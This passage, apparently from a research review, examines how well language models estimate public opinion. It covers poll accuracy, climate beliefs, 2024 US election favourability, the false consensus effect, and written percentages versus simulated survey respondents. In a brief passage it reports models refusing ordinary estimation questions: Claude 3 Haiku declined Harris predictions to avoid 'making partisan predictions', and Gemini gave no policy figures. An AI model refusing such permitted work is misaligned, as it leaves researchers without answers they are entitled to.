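More recent models seem to estimate differences between groups better than the overall level of support. Bang and colleagues asked for estimates for 20 groups of Americans, including men, women, party members and ideological groups, on 246 questions from weekly polls in October and November 2026. On average, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as polling 27 members of each group. When the prompt included the real result for the whole population, that number rose to 163.

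Most of the gain came from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model estimates national support for a policy at 50% and Republican support at 30%, but a poll shows that national support is 60%. The model's Republican figure is probably too low too. Subtracting its predicted 20-point gap from the poll's national figure gives a better estimate for Republicans, 40%. This correction alone raised Claude Fable 5.2 from 27 respondents to 116, so its predicted gaps between groups must have been fairly good.

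### When real survey data help

Adding real data to the prompt can also make an estimate worse. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) found this for estimates of how many people others think support climate action. In 2021 and 2022, the Gallup World Poll asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many other people in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people believed that only 43% were.

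The models had to predict how willing people in each country believed others to be. A model with an accurate figure for actual willingness would still be badly wrong unless it also accounted for people underestimating one another. The researchers queried four of the cheaper models of 2024 and 2025 between November 2025 and January 2026. At first they gave the models only the country's name. In other runs they added information such as average age, national income and the real share of people who were willing.

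| Model | Average error with country name only (points) | Average error with real willingness added (points) | Predicted gap between willingness and belief, with all data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 27.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.2 |

The real gap between willingness and belief averaged 28.7 points. The last column shows why the same data helped two models and hurt the other two. If 70% of people in a country are willing to pay, the average gap implies that people there believe about 41% of others are willing. With their own average gaps, Claude would estimate 43% and GPT-4o mini 55%. The estimates from GPT-4o mini and Gemini stayed too close to the figure in the prompt, as if people's beliefs about others nearly matched what those others would do.

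The prompts told the models not to use remembered statistics or survey results. Their estimates from a country name alone may therefore be less accurate than they could have been, though the models may not have followed the instruction. To check for recall, Powdthavee and Geiger gave the models false willingness figures, which were low for countries where willingness was high and high where it was low. The errors of GPT, Gemini and Llama rose, so those models were using the figures. Claude's error rose by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. Swapping the countries' names made little difference for any of the models. Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models were reasoning from the data in the prompt, but these tests don't establish whether that is true of Claude, the most accurate of the four.

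Accuracy depended on the country, as it did in the surveys that Bang and colleagues used. All four models did worse in countries that were poorer or where fewer people use the internet. When the researchers asked about American beliefs on 24 climate questions, mostly about policy, the average error was 3.7 points for Llama, 8.3 for Claude and 17.0 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini gave no figures, probably because of a filter on policy questions.

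Newer models make better use of real results. Bang and colleagues put half the results of a weekly American poll in the prompt and asked for the other half. All thirteen models in this test improved, and Claude Fable 5.2 went from 31 respondents to 54. The gain depended on having results from the same survey. In a similar test, results from other pollsters in the same week raised Fable 5.2's figure only from 30 to 31. This is partly because surveys often contain sets of similar questions, such as ratings of several politicians, and one real rating predicts the others well.

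A recent poll result on the same question was better still. When the weekly poll repeated a question within five weeks, the earlier result was as informative as 286 respondents, compared with 18 to 86 for the models' unaided estimates. This suggests that a model with web access should do well on subjects that pollsters cover constantly, such as whether voters like a presidential candidate.

### Harris and Trump in 2024

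Web access didn't have that effect in the 2024 US election. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. Some questions required predictions of exit poll results, including the percentage of voters with a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, compared these predictions with five polls from July to October 2024, by Ipsos, ABC News with Ipsos, Quinnipiac, Gallup and CNN. All the models came out before July 2024, so this evidence is the oldest in the group and a poor guide to the size of errors today.

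On average over the period, all nine models that gave usable figures put Harris's favourability above the polls. The abstract gives the excess as "10–40%", while the main text says the median model was 10 to 15 points too high. These are compatible if the abstract's figures are percentage points and cover the full range of models. The median estimate was about 60%, so the polls must have averaged 45% to 50%. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were at the top of the range, with estimates well above 80%, more than 30 points too high. Parikh and colleagues also write that errors "routinely exceeded" 20 to 30 points for many models, but that can be true of at most four of the nine, because the median model was only 10 to 15 points too high.

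In the only complete answer the paper prints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable for Harris on 23 September 2024. This is lower than its average, which was above the polls, so some of its other answers must have been much higher.

For Trump, the errors were smaller and changed direction with the poll. The models put him 5 to 8 points below the Quinnipiac and Gallup results but above the other three polls, with the largest gap, 10 to 15 points, for ABC News. The ABC News and Quinnipiac results must have been about 15 points apart, although both polls interviewed people on the same five days in August, so much of this variation came from the polls. They differed perhaps because ABC News sampled all adults online and Quinnipiac sampled likely voters by phone.

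Web access didn't reliably bring the estimates of Harris closer to the polls. The researchers could compare versions with and without it for only two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 1.0 Pro with web access was among the most accurate, but the version without it refused to answer, so the effect of web access on that model is unknown. GPT-4 gave no usable figures for either candidate. Claude 3 Haiku answered about Trump but refused to answer about Harris, with the stated aim of avoiding "making partisan predictions or influencing political outcomes".

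### What the direction of an error can show

All nine models overestimated a Democrat's popularity. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles a left-leaning error, but they warn that they measured the models' predictions about voters, not the models' own preferences. A left lean may have distorted the models' estimates of public opinion, but at least three other explanations deserve consideration.

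The most likely explanation is skewed training text. Harris became a candidate in July 2024, after the release of every model in the study, so their training text contained little or nothing about how voters would receive her campaign. If the people who had written about her earlier liked her more than the public did, models would overestimate her popularity whatever their own stance. Trump had been in the news for a decade, and the models' estimates for him were both closer together and closer to the polls. But skewed training text doesn't easily explain the differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the most accurate on Harris, while the same company's GPT-4o was more than 30 points too high. Differences in training text or post-training might account for this gap.

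The request for a forecast may have added to the error. The prompt asked what voters would tell exit pollsters after the election, but the benchmark polls were taken weeks or months before, and three of the five sampled all adults, not only voters. A model with accurate information about current polls could still predict a gain for Harris. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that its prediction "assumes a slight improvement in Harris's favorability compared to current polls". A reasonable forecast of such a gain might account for a few points of the error, but not for 30.

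Refusals matter less here because they can't explain the errors in the models that answered. If the three models that declined would have given lower figures, the remaining estimates make models in general look more favourable to Harris than they were. But even if all three had been perfectly accurate, nine out of twelve estimates would still have been too high.

Other results in the same data fit poorly with a simple political explanation. A model whose stance inflated Harris's popularity would presumably deflate Trump's, yet the models' estimates of his popularity were higher than those in three of the five polls. Cen and colleagues also worked out which candidate each model's predictions implied would win. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of Harris voters, 70% of Trump voters and 45% of all voters will give a certain answer. Leaving other candidates aside, these figures are consistent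 only if Harris voters make up 62.5% of the total. Across many exit-poll questions, the implied winner was sometimes Harris and sometimes Trump, even for the same model. Some predictions also contradicted each other. GPT-4o's estimate of the share who expected life to get better for the next generation was lower for all voters than for Biden voters, Harris voters or Trump voters.

Another set of questions in this dataset, the partial exception mentioned at the start, comes closer to measuring stance. Cen and colleagues asked which candidate was the most likable, the most corrupt and so on. Harris scored high on "compassionate" and Trump on "corrupt", which suggests a lean, but they scored about equally on "likable" and "trustworthy". The scores are averages over all the models, and many answers named no candidate, so they can't show whether GPT-4o in particular leaned toward Harris. They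 are also ambiguous, since a model's answer to "most likable" might be an estimate of public opinion.

Models also share errors on subjects where politics can't be the cause. In the study of everyday behaviour, all four models rated mumbling at the movies as less acceptable than people did, and kissing there as more acceptable. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books make such kissing look more normal than it is, and that the models don't account for mumbling being the politest way to talk during a film. The errors of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from competing companies, agree 93% of the time, which also suggests a common source, such as the public record that both learned from. But the two models may also have similar stances, which could produce the same agreement.

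A shared error in one party's favour is therefore weak evidence of a shared political stance. The extreme figure from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo is the most likely to reflect an effect of stance, since neither the forecast nor the missing models can explain an error of 30 points. To show that stance caused it, a researcher would need each model's own opinion of Harris as well as its estimate of her popularity, and ideally a second version of the same model with a different opinion.

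## Experiments that ask for the model's view and for most people's view

Parikh and colleagues had the models' predictions about Harris's popularity, but not the models' own views of her. A more direct method is to ask the same model both what it thinks about a subject and what most people think about it. If the answers differ and the second is correct, the model is not simply repeating its own view, at least on that subject. If the answers match, there are several possible reasons, which psychologists have debated for decades in research on people. Their arguments help with models too.

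### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a supermarket films a customer praising the shop and asks permission to use the film in a commercial. Students given this story estimated what percentage of their peers would sign the release, and later said what they would do themselves. Those who would sign estimated 75.6% on average, and those who would refuse estimated 57.3%. The same thing happened with the other three stories, and the average gap was 17 points.

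This gap is the false consensus effect. It is a relative measure, so people can show it without overestimating support for their own side. In another story, students chose between writing a term paper alone and writing it in a group. Of these students, 80% preferred to write alone, but those who did estimated that share at 67.4%. They underestimated their own side by nearly 13 points and still showed the effect, because the students who preferred group papers estimated the same share at 45.9%.

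The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the students may have reasoned well, although the word "false" suggests otherwise. A common trait is more likely than a rare one to turn up in any one person. Dawes (1999) later pointed out that correlation works in both directions, so finding a trait in one person, even yourself, makes it more likely that the trait is common.

Suppose you know nothing about the share of people, p, who would say yes to a question, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. You then learn that one member of the population says yes, namely yourself. By Bayes' rule, each value of p becomes more or less plausible in proportion to the chance it gave to that yes, which is p itself. The new probability density is 2p, and the best estimate is its average:

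∫ p × 2p dp = 2/3, taken from 0 to 1

Someone who would say no arrives at 1/3 by the same reasoning. So two people who reason perfectly can differ by 33 points, more than the gap in any of the four stories.

The general rule is that after k yeses from n people, the best estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so your own answer matters less as you learn more people's answers. If two people who disagree both know how the same n others answered, their estimates should differ by only 1/(n + 3). The difference is 4.3 points with 20 others and 0.1 points with 1,000.

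Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, found that people don't adjust this much. They asked students how many participants in an earlier experiment had agreed to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. They then told the students to suppose that they had met 20 of the participants by chance and that all 20 had agreed. Students who would have worn the board still gave estimates about 15 points higher than those who would have refused, more than three times the difference the rule allows.

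### Relating a person's views to their errors

Krueger and Clement also used a stricter test, which Krueger and another colleague had first reported in 1993. For each statement, the researcher subtracts the real percentage of people who agree from a person's estimate of it. The researcher then correlates these errors with the person's own answers, counting agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0. A positive correlation means that the person exaggerates the popularity of the views they hold relative to those they reject.

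In their example, 70% of cinema-goers like actors A and B, and 30% like C and D. One viewer likes A, B and C but not D, and reasonably assumes that other people have similar tastes. If this viewer estimates 80% for each of the first three and 20% for D, the errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10 points, and their correlation with the viewer's tastes is 0.66. If the viewer instead estimates 60% and 40%, the errors are −10, −10, +30 and +10, and the correlation is −0.17. Both sets of estimates follow the viewer's tastes perfectly and rank the actors in the same order, but only the first set exaggerates.

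In their main experiment, 122 students agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and later estimated how many people would agree with each. On average, the students' own answers had a correlation of 0.35 with their estimates and 0.16 with the errors in those estimates, so some of the projection was mistaken. Explaining the bias to students beforehand didn't reduce it, and neither did showing them the correct percentage after every estimate.

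But the students would have done no better by ignoring their own views. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the real percentages, and almost none of that correlation remained once Krueger and Clement controlled for the students' own answers. The little they knew about which statements were more popular seems to have come from their own views.

### Why a model's stance should count for almost nothing

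A language model has much less reason than a person to rely on its own view when estimating what others think, because it has read about the views of many people. On new polls, Bang and colleagues found Claude Fable 5.2's estimates to be as accurate as a sample of 49 respondents. If we treat the model as having heard from 49 people, counting its own view as one more answer should make its estimate of how many people agree about 2 points higher when it agrees than when it disagrees. This is a rough guide, but it is far below the 17-point gap that Ross and colleagues found in students.

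Even 2 points is probably too much. Dawes's argument works because a student belongs to the student population and can treat their own answer as that of a randomly chosen student. A model isn't a member of the US public, and its stance depends heavily on post-training. If a developer trains a model to oppose the death penalty, the model's opposition is evidence about the developer and should have no effect on the model's estimate of what Americans think.

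We should still expect a model's stances and estimates to agree much of the time. Many claims are popular because they are true, and a model that has learned they are true will also have learned that most people accept them. The popular view may also be the one a model has read most often. Experiments should therefore test whether the estimate changes with the stance more than the facts justify.

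### Two questions about 4,407 statements

The largest experiment of this kind is in Nguyen, Watts and Whiting's *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025). They used 4,407 short statements, including proverb-like sayings, plain facts and sentences from political campaign emails, and asked two questions about each: "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Do you think most other people would agree with this statement?" They recruited 2,046 American online workers, who each rated 50 statements, so about 23 people rated each statement. They also put both questions to 35 models, from small open models to GPT-5, in a separate chat for each question so that the first answer couldn't influence the second.

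Each model received two main scores. Consensus is the percentage of statements on which the model's own answer matches the majority answer among people. Awareness is the percentage on which it correctly predicts the majority answer, whatever its own. The researchers combined the two by taking the square root of their product, so a model with 80% consensus and 90% awareness would score about 85%.

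For example, 12 of the 21 people who rated the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. Claude 3 Opus disagreed with it but predicted that most people would agree, which lowered its consensus score and raised its awareness score. We would expect this pattern from a model that knows what people think independently of its own view.

On average, a model's two answers differed only about 10% of the time, mostly on sayings. Even when they differed, the model's estimate of most people's view could be independent of its own stance but wrong. For example, GPT-3.5 was very likely to agree that "Experience is imperative to run a country" but more likely than not to deny that most people would. When people were asked, 19 of 22 agreed.

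The scores also allow a rough calculation that the paper doesn't make. The average combined score was 72%, and most models had similar consensus and awareness scores, so a typical model's own answer went against the majority on about 28% of statements. Its own answer differed from its prediction of most people's answer on 10% of statements. In each of these cases exactly one of the two matched the majority, and the similar scores imply that each did so about half the time. This leaves about 23% of statements on which the model disagreed with most people but predicted that they would share its answer, which is about four-fifths of the statements on which it was in the minority.

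The two answers matched on 90% of statements. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have matched on only about 60%. This looks a lot like projection, but shared errors could also arise in at least four other ways.

The human majority is uncertain. If 12 of 21 raters agree with a saying, most of a different 21 might easily have rejected it. If the raters' majority differs from the wider public's, a model that gives the public's view in answer to both questions would seem wrong on both.

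A question's format can also push both answers in the same direction. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that rewording questions as yes/no questions significantly affected models' answers in English, German and Polish. Both of Nguyen and colleagues' questions have this format, so a model biased towards "yes" or "no" would often give matching answers for reasons unrelated to opinion.

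A third possibility is that the model misreads a statement, or has seen it mostly in unusual contexts, and so answers both questions about the wrong idea.

Finally, the influence may run the other way, from the model's estimate of most people's view to the view it expresses. A model without a settled view on a saying might answer "Do you agree?" with the answer it thinks people usually give. If that estimate is wrong, both answers will be wrong because of it. Nguyen and colleagues tried several prompts on some GPT models and concluded that these models probably weren't guessing what the user believed. That doesn't rule out that they were guessing what people in general believe.

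The answers also match less often when the questions take a different form. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found that three models' most likely answers differed from the top answers in their written percentages on 32% to 44% of World Values Survey questions. The 10% figure therefore does not apply to language models in general. Yes/no answers are also too coarse to detect most of the errors that matter. A model whose stance moved its estimate from 80% to 60% would still say that most people agree.

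### Views that the researcher assigns

In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) tried to repeat the experiment by Ross and colleagues with four models from 2023 and 2024. They had each model play 40 students with different names, male or female and Korean or European American. The original method needs people on both sides of a choice, but the models' characters were too often on the same side. For example, all 40 characters chose to write the term paper alone when played by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus or Llama 2.

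The researchers therefore assigned the choices. They told the model that its character had picked one option and asked what percentage of people would agree, then did the same with the other option. The table shows how many percentage points higher the model's estimate for an option was when its character had picked it.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Students in 1977 |
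|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Speeding ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| Average | 7.8 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

Choi and colleagues give 17.2 as the students' gap for the space programme, but that is the average for all four stories. The correct figure is 8.9, so GPT-4 and Llama 2 showed about twice the students' gap on that story. Averaged across the stories, all four models showed a smaller gap than the students.

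Twelve of the sixteen gaps were statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the 40 characters' answers were nearly copies of one answer. The characters differed only in name, sex and nationality, and the researchers had turned off random variation in the models' replies. Some of the numbers also look like stock replies. For the term paper, Claude 3 Opus's average estimate was 60% agreement with whichever option its character had picked, and GPT-4's was the same for the space programme. The models may have given this figure because "about 60% would agree with me" is a plausible thing for a student to say.

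The larger problem is that the model was playing a student with an assigned choice rather than expressing its own stance. Real students who have made a choice give higher estimates of how many others would make it than students who chose differently. A model that knew this and played the part well would show the same false consensus effect. Similarly, when Krueger and Clement told students how another person had answered a question, the students expected that person to overestimate agreement and predicted the size of the effect almost exactly.

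A second experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests that the models were responding to the prompt as a whole. Adding an argument against the assigned choice often reversed the effect. On the supermarket story, Claude 3 Opus's gap went from 25.5 points in favour of the assigned choice to 29.5 points against it, and Mixtral's went from 40.5 in favour to 33.0 against. One paragraph would not usually reverse a settled belief. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced some of the gaps. GPT-4's gap on the space programme, for example, fell from 20.0 to 0.3. But a more elaborate method, in which the model also reconsidered its reasoning, raised GPT-4's gap on the supermarket story from 8.3 to 24.5.

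YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, also assigned views to models but found the opposite error in three of them, which underestimated how many others shared the view they had been given. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 copies of a model discussed a rule as a group, such as a neighbourhood ban on gas-powered leaf blowers. The prompts gave 16 copies private reasons to oppose the rule and gave the other 4 copies reasons to support it. After the discussion, YS privately asked the opponents what percentage of the group opposed the rule. The true figure was 80%, but the average estimate was 66% for GPT-4o mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi K2.7.

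The prompts and the discussion explain much of this. The prompts in YS told opponents of the rule that other people seemed to support it, and asked them to fit in. Most then kept their objections to themselves, with 64% of opponents speaking neutrally or favourably for GPT-4o mini, 87% for GPT-4o and 94% for Kimi K2.7. An outsider to such a discussion would also have underestimated the opposition. YS concludes that the models inferred the false consensus from what they observed rather than repeating the prompt. But the follow-up that removed the misleading sentence measured what the models said in public, not their estimates, so it can't settle whether that conclusion is right.

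The estimates were much higher than the discussion alone would suggest. If the 4 supporters always spoke in favour, only about 29%, 10% and 5% of the comments would have opposed the rule for the three models. Each model's estimate was 37 to 39 points above its figure. The models may have given some weight to their own assigned view, as Dawes would recommend, or allowed for others also keeping quiet.

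In both experiments, the assigned view was only one of several things in the prompt that affected the estimate. We can learn little from either about a model's own stance. The discussion groups were also invented, so a model could not have learned their opinions in training the way it can learn Americans' opinions on the death penalty.

### The stricter test applied to a model

No published study appears to have applied the stricter test to a language model. The closest is *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that recreates twelve well-known experiments on people, including the one by Ross and colleagues. In that experiment, models make their own choices in the stories and estimate what their peers would choose. But the benchmark uses the original test, which compares the average estimates of the two sides, and it gives models higher scores for behaving like people.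 In the researchers' example, a model with no significant false consensus effect gets an agreement score of about 0.20 out of 1.

The stricter test would be easy to run. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, three models take the same stance on six policies and estimate the percentage of people who support each.

| Policy | Real support | Stance of all three models | Model A's estimate | Model B's estimate | Model C's estimate |
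|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | Agree | 84 | 84 | 71 |
| 2 | 66 | Agree | 78 | 54 | 65 |
| 3 | 46 | Agree | 52 | 52 | 55 |
| 4 | 54 | Disagree | 48 | 48 | 45 |
| 5 | 34 | Disagree | 22 | 46 | 35 |
| 6 | 22 | Disagree | 16 | 16 | 29 |

Yes/no questions could not distinguish the three models. Each model estimates majority support for exactly the policies it agrees with, so its answers about its own view and most people's view always match. Each is also right about the majority on four of the six policies.

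Model A overestimates support for every policy it agrees with and underestimates support for every policy it rejects, by 8 points on average in both cases. The correlation between its stances and its errors is 0.94. Model B's errors are just as large, but they cancel out within each group, and its correlation is 0. We would have good reason to suspect that Model A's stance affects its estimates, but no such reason for Model B.

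Model C's estimates depend heavily on its own stance, but its correlation is only 0.05, which makes it look as free of projection as Model B. Its formula moves the real figure halfway to 50%, then adds 7 points if the model agrees with the policy and subtracts 7 if it disagrees. The test misses the effect of stance because moving every figure towards 50% lowers the estimates for popular policies, which are mostly the ones the model agrees with, and this hides the points added for agreement. Real models often understate differences in opinion, so this could easily happen in practice.

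A regression can separate the two effects:

estimate = a + b × real support + c × stance

Stance is 1 if the model agrees and 0 if it disagrees. The coefficient c is the number of points that agreement adds to the estimate when real support stays the same. It is about 15 for Model A, 2 for Model B and 14 for Model C.

A real test would need many more statements, about 150 to distinguish a correlation of 0.16 (the average among Krueger and Clement's students) from chance. Nguyen and colleagues' collection is large enough, and a researcher could replace their second question with a request for a percentage. But only about 23 people rated each statement, so the figures for real support are typically off by around 10 points when opinion is divided. Because of this error, some of the effect of a view's real popularity would appear in the regression as an effect of the model's stance. Questions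 from large national polls would be better.

The test also requires a model that takes sides on at least some questions, because a stance that is always neutral can't be correlated with the model's errors. Researchers could force a neutral model to choose, but its answer might differ from what it would tell an ordinary user. It would make more sense to check whether the model's estimates are too close to an even split.

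Even a large effect wouldn't prove that the stance caused the errors, because skewed training text could produce both. To rule out the original text as the cause, a researcher could post-train two copies of the same base model to take different stances. Both copies would have learned from the same original text.

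## Experiments that compare answering a question with describing the answers

Gong and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini usually matched a survey better when it wrote down the percentage of people giving each answer than when it simulated individual respondents. If a model answering in a role drew its answers at random from what it knows about the group, the two methods would give about the same results. In most experiments the results differ a lot, and the written percentages are closer to the survey.

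### How large the difference is

Meister and colleagues ran the comparison that later studies build on. They had models represent six American groups (Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people) on 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, and various countries on the 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions that divide countries most. For example, 95% of people in Pakistan called drinking alcohol morally unacceptable, compared with 6% in Japan. For a less political subject, the researchers paid 346 people to rate how likely they were to read books from a list of 235.

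One version of the prompt only named the group, and another also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table shows the total variation distance from the human answers, averaged over the two versions, so each figure partly reflects estimates made with the help of real answers.

| Model | Written percentages | List of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Flattened token probabilities |
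|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

A uniform guess had an error of 0.363. All five models did better than that when they wrote percentages, and GPT-4's error was 37% lower. But for every model that provided token probabilities, those probabilities were less accurate than a uniform guess. GPT-4's token probabilities alone would have suggested that it knew nothing useful about these groups.

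The last column helps explain the failure. Meister and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that evens out the token probabilities without changing their order. This halved GPT-4's error. If the order had carried no information, flattening the probabilities could hardly have done better than the uniform guess, so GPT-4 must have ranked the answers fairly sensibly but put far too much probability on its top answer. However, they used the real human answers to choose the temperature, which is impossible for a question that hasn't been surveyed. Flattening also barely helped Llama 3 70B.

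### Comparison with human guessers

Meister and colleagues also had people guess the percentages, which makes the comparison fairer than in the study of everyday behaviour, where people gave only their own ratings. Online workers estimated how the American groups had answered the OpinionQA and book questions, with four estimates per question. GPT-4's verbalised percentages were 0.204 from the real answers, while the workers' were 0.250 away. Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku were also closer than the workers, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was slightly further away, at 0.259.

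The workers were told to answer each question themselves before guessing how others had answered, which may have strengthened any false consensus effect. On the OpinionQA questions, 73% of the workers were Democrats, so their own views were also a poor guide to the country's.

Meister and colleagues don't regard beating these workers as much of an achievement. They cite earlier research in which people misjudged the opposing party's opinions, and write that it would be "highly questionable" to base a survey on such guesses. Their data give this warning only weak support. When workers saw just the name of the group, their OpinionQA estimates were 0.297 from the real answers for groups they belonged to and 0.322 for other groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they are right that beating the workers isn't much of an achievement, since GPT-4's error of 0.204 means that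 about a fifth of the respondents would have to change their answers to match its estimate.

### Simulated respondents on 100 Pew questions

Researchers who replace survey respondents with a model usually give it many personas and collect one answer from each. The list of 30 answers and the token probabilities are both shortcuts for this procedure. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested the full procedure with GPT-4o on 100 Pew questions, each with five ordered answers. They wrote 100 personas that specified race, sex, age, education, income and party, in combinations taken from real Pew respondents.

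The distance between the simulated respondents' answers and the survey's was 0.46. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for the percentages, once per question and without a persona, the distance was 0.22.

To see why the simulated respondents did so badly, Jang and colleagues combined 20 of the questions with 5 personas and put each of the 100 combinations to GPT-4o 50 times. For 57 combinations the model gave the same answer every time, and for 80 it gave one answer more than 90% of the time. A real person would also tend to repeat an answer, but each persona's six traits describe many real people who disagree with one another, and the model gives nearly all of them the same opinion. Variety in the overall results then has to come mostly from differences between personas.

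The personas may not have resembled the people who answered each question, so Jang and colleagues repeated the test with personas copied from that question's actual respondents. The distance was 0.484, no better than before.

Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's percentages were worst, they were closer to the survey than the simulated respondents were, with an error of 0.339 versus 0.494. This demanding test counts against another objection, that the percentages might have been good only on subjects GPT-4o knew and that personas might be safer elsewhere. Across all 100 questions, the errors of the two methods had a correlation of almost exactly zero, so knowing more about a question did not make the answers in personas any more accurate.

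The researchers also tried a fix for projects that need a separate answer from each persona. For each prompt, they randomly varied the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona description. The table shows how far each method's results were from the survey's.

| Model | Simulated respondents | Simulated respondents with varied prompts | One direct request |
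|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Almost anything that spreads out such uniform answers will bring them closer to a survey, so the improvement could be noise. Two checks suggest that it isn't only that. With varied prompts, the gaps between GPT-4o's Democratic and Republican personas followed the real gaps more closely. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68, although a rise of that size across 25 questions could be chance. Qwen3 8B provides better evidence. Its simulated respondents moved much closer to the percentages that the same model had written, from a distance of 0.51 to 0.29, and ended up nearer to those percentages than to an even split. The knowledge behind the percentages seems to affect the answers in personas too, once something makes the model less likely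 to repeat a single answer.

### Describing a distribution that the prompt contains

Jang and colleagues present their survey result as one case of a general split between what models know and what they do. Much of their evidence for the split comes from artificial tasks. In one, they told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to write out the probabilities, it was nearly perfect.

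The second half of that result is unsurprising because the correct answer was in the prompt. Repeating 70/30 shows that the model understood the instruction, not that it knew anything about the world. The same is true of the biased coin that Meister and colleagues described to their models. These tasks show that a model can understand a distribution and still fail to sample from it. But the claim that models know more about public opinion than their simulated respondents show rests on the survey test, where GPT-4o had to supply the figures itself. Pew had published its results years earlier, so the model may have remembered some of them. If so, remembering them made its percentages more accurate but did little to improve its simulated respondents.

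The distinction matters for newer models, because Jang and colleagues tested them only on artificial tasks. In the 70/30 task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose A every time, while GPT-5.4 chose it in 77% of calls, close to the 70% target. The failure to sample is much milder in some recent models than in GPT-4o, but these results don't measure how well either model knows public opinion.

The artificial tasks also raise doubts about whether writing a list of 30 answers counts as simulation, as Meister and colleagues assume. They use the extra error in the lists to measure how far models fall short of simulating what they know. That extra error ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Claude 3 Opus. But when Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write lists of 20, it produced almost the same sequence every time. They classify the method as describing because the model was laying out a distribution in the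 form of a list. On this view, the extra error partly reflects a difference between two ways of describing, and comparing descriptions with separate answers given in personas is a cleaner test.

### When the most likely answers disagree

Percentages can match a survey better overall and still be highest for the wrong answer. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues had three open models answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. They compared the token probabilities for those answers with the percentages the models wrote for the same places. On average, the most likely answer differed between the two on 37% of the questions.

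Neither method was clearly better at finding the most popular answer. On a score that gives partial credit for near misses, the written percentages got between 0.77 and 0.81 and the token probabilities between 0.75 and 0.81. The written percentages did better overall because they were closer to showing how divided people were. They slightly overstated the division, while the token probabilities from answering the question greatly understated it. Normalised entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread, averaged 0.77 for the human answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for the written percentages and only 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities.

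The 37% may also overstate the conflict, because the percentages are flat. If a model writes 30/28/22/20, its top answer leads by only two points, and a trivial change would put another answer first. Liu and colleagues call the written percentages the model's knowledge and the token probabilities its behaviour, since the token probabilities determine which answer it picks. But writing percentages when a user asks for them is also behaviour.

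Percentages spread evenly across the answers can produce strange rankings. Liu and colleagues ranked the 66 countries by how well their answers matched the percentages written by OLMo 3.1 32B, an American model trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolia came second, behind the United States or Northern Ireland, because Mongolians' answers are also spread almost evenly. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

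| Country | OLMo's percentages | Uniform guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

OLMo improved on a uniform guess by almost four times as much for the United States as for Mongolia. The prompt for this ranking asked for one set of percentages based on "how humans may respond", again without naming a country, and the researchers compared that set with every country's answers. Mongolia's position therefore doesn't show whether OLMo can estimate Mongolian opinion. The same problem makes a model with evenly spread token probabilities appear to side with the most divided group.

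Liu and colleagues propose to combine the two distributions:

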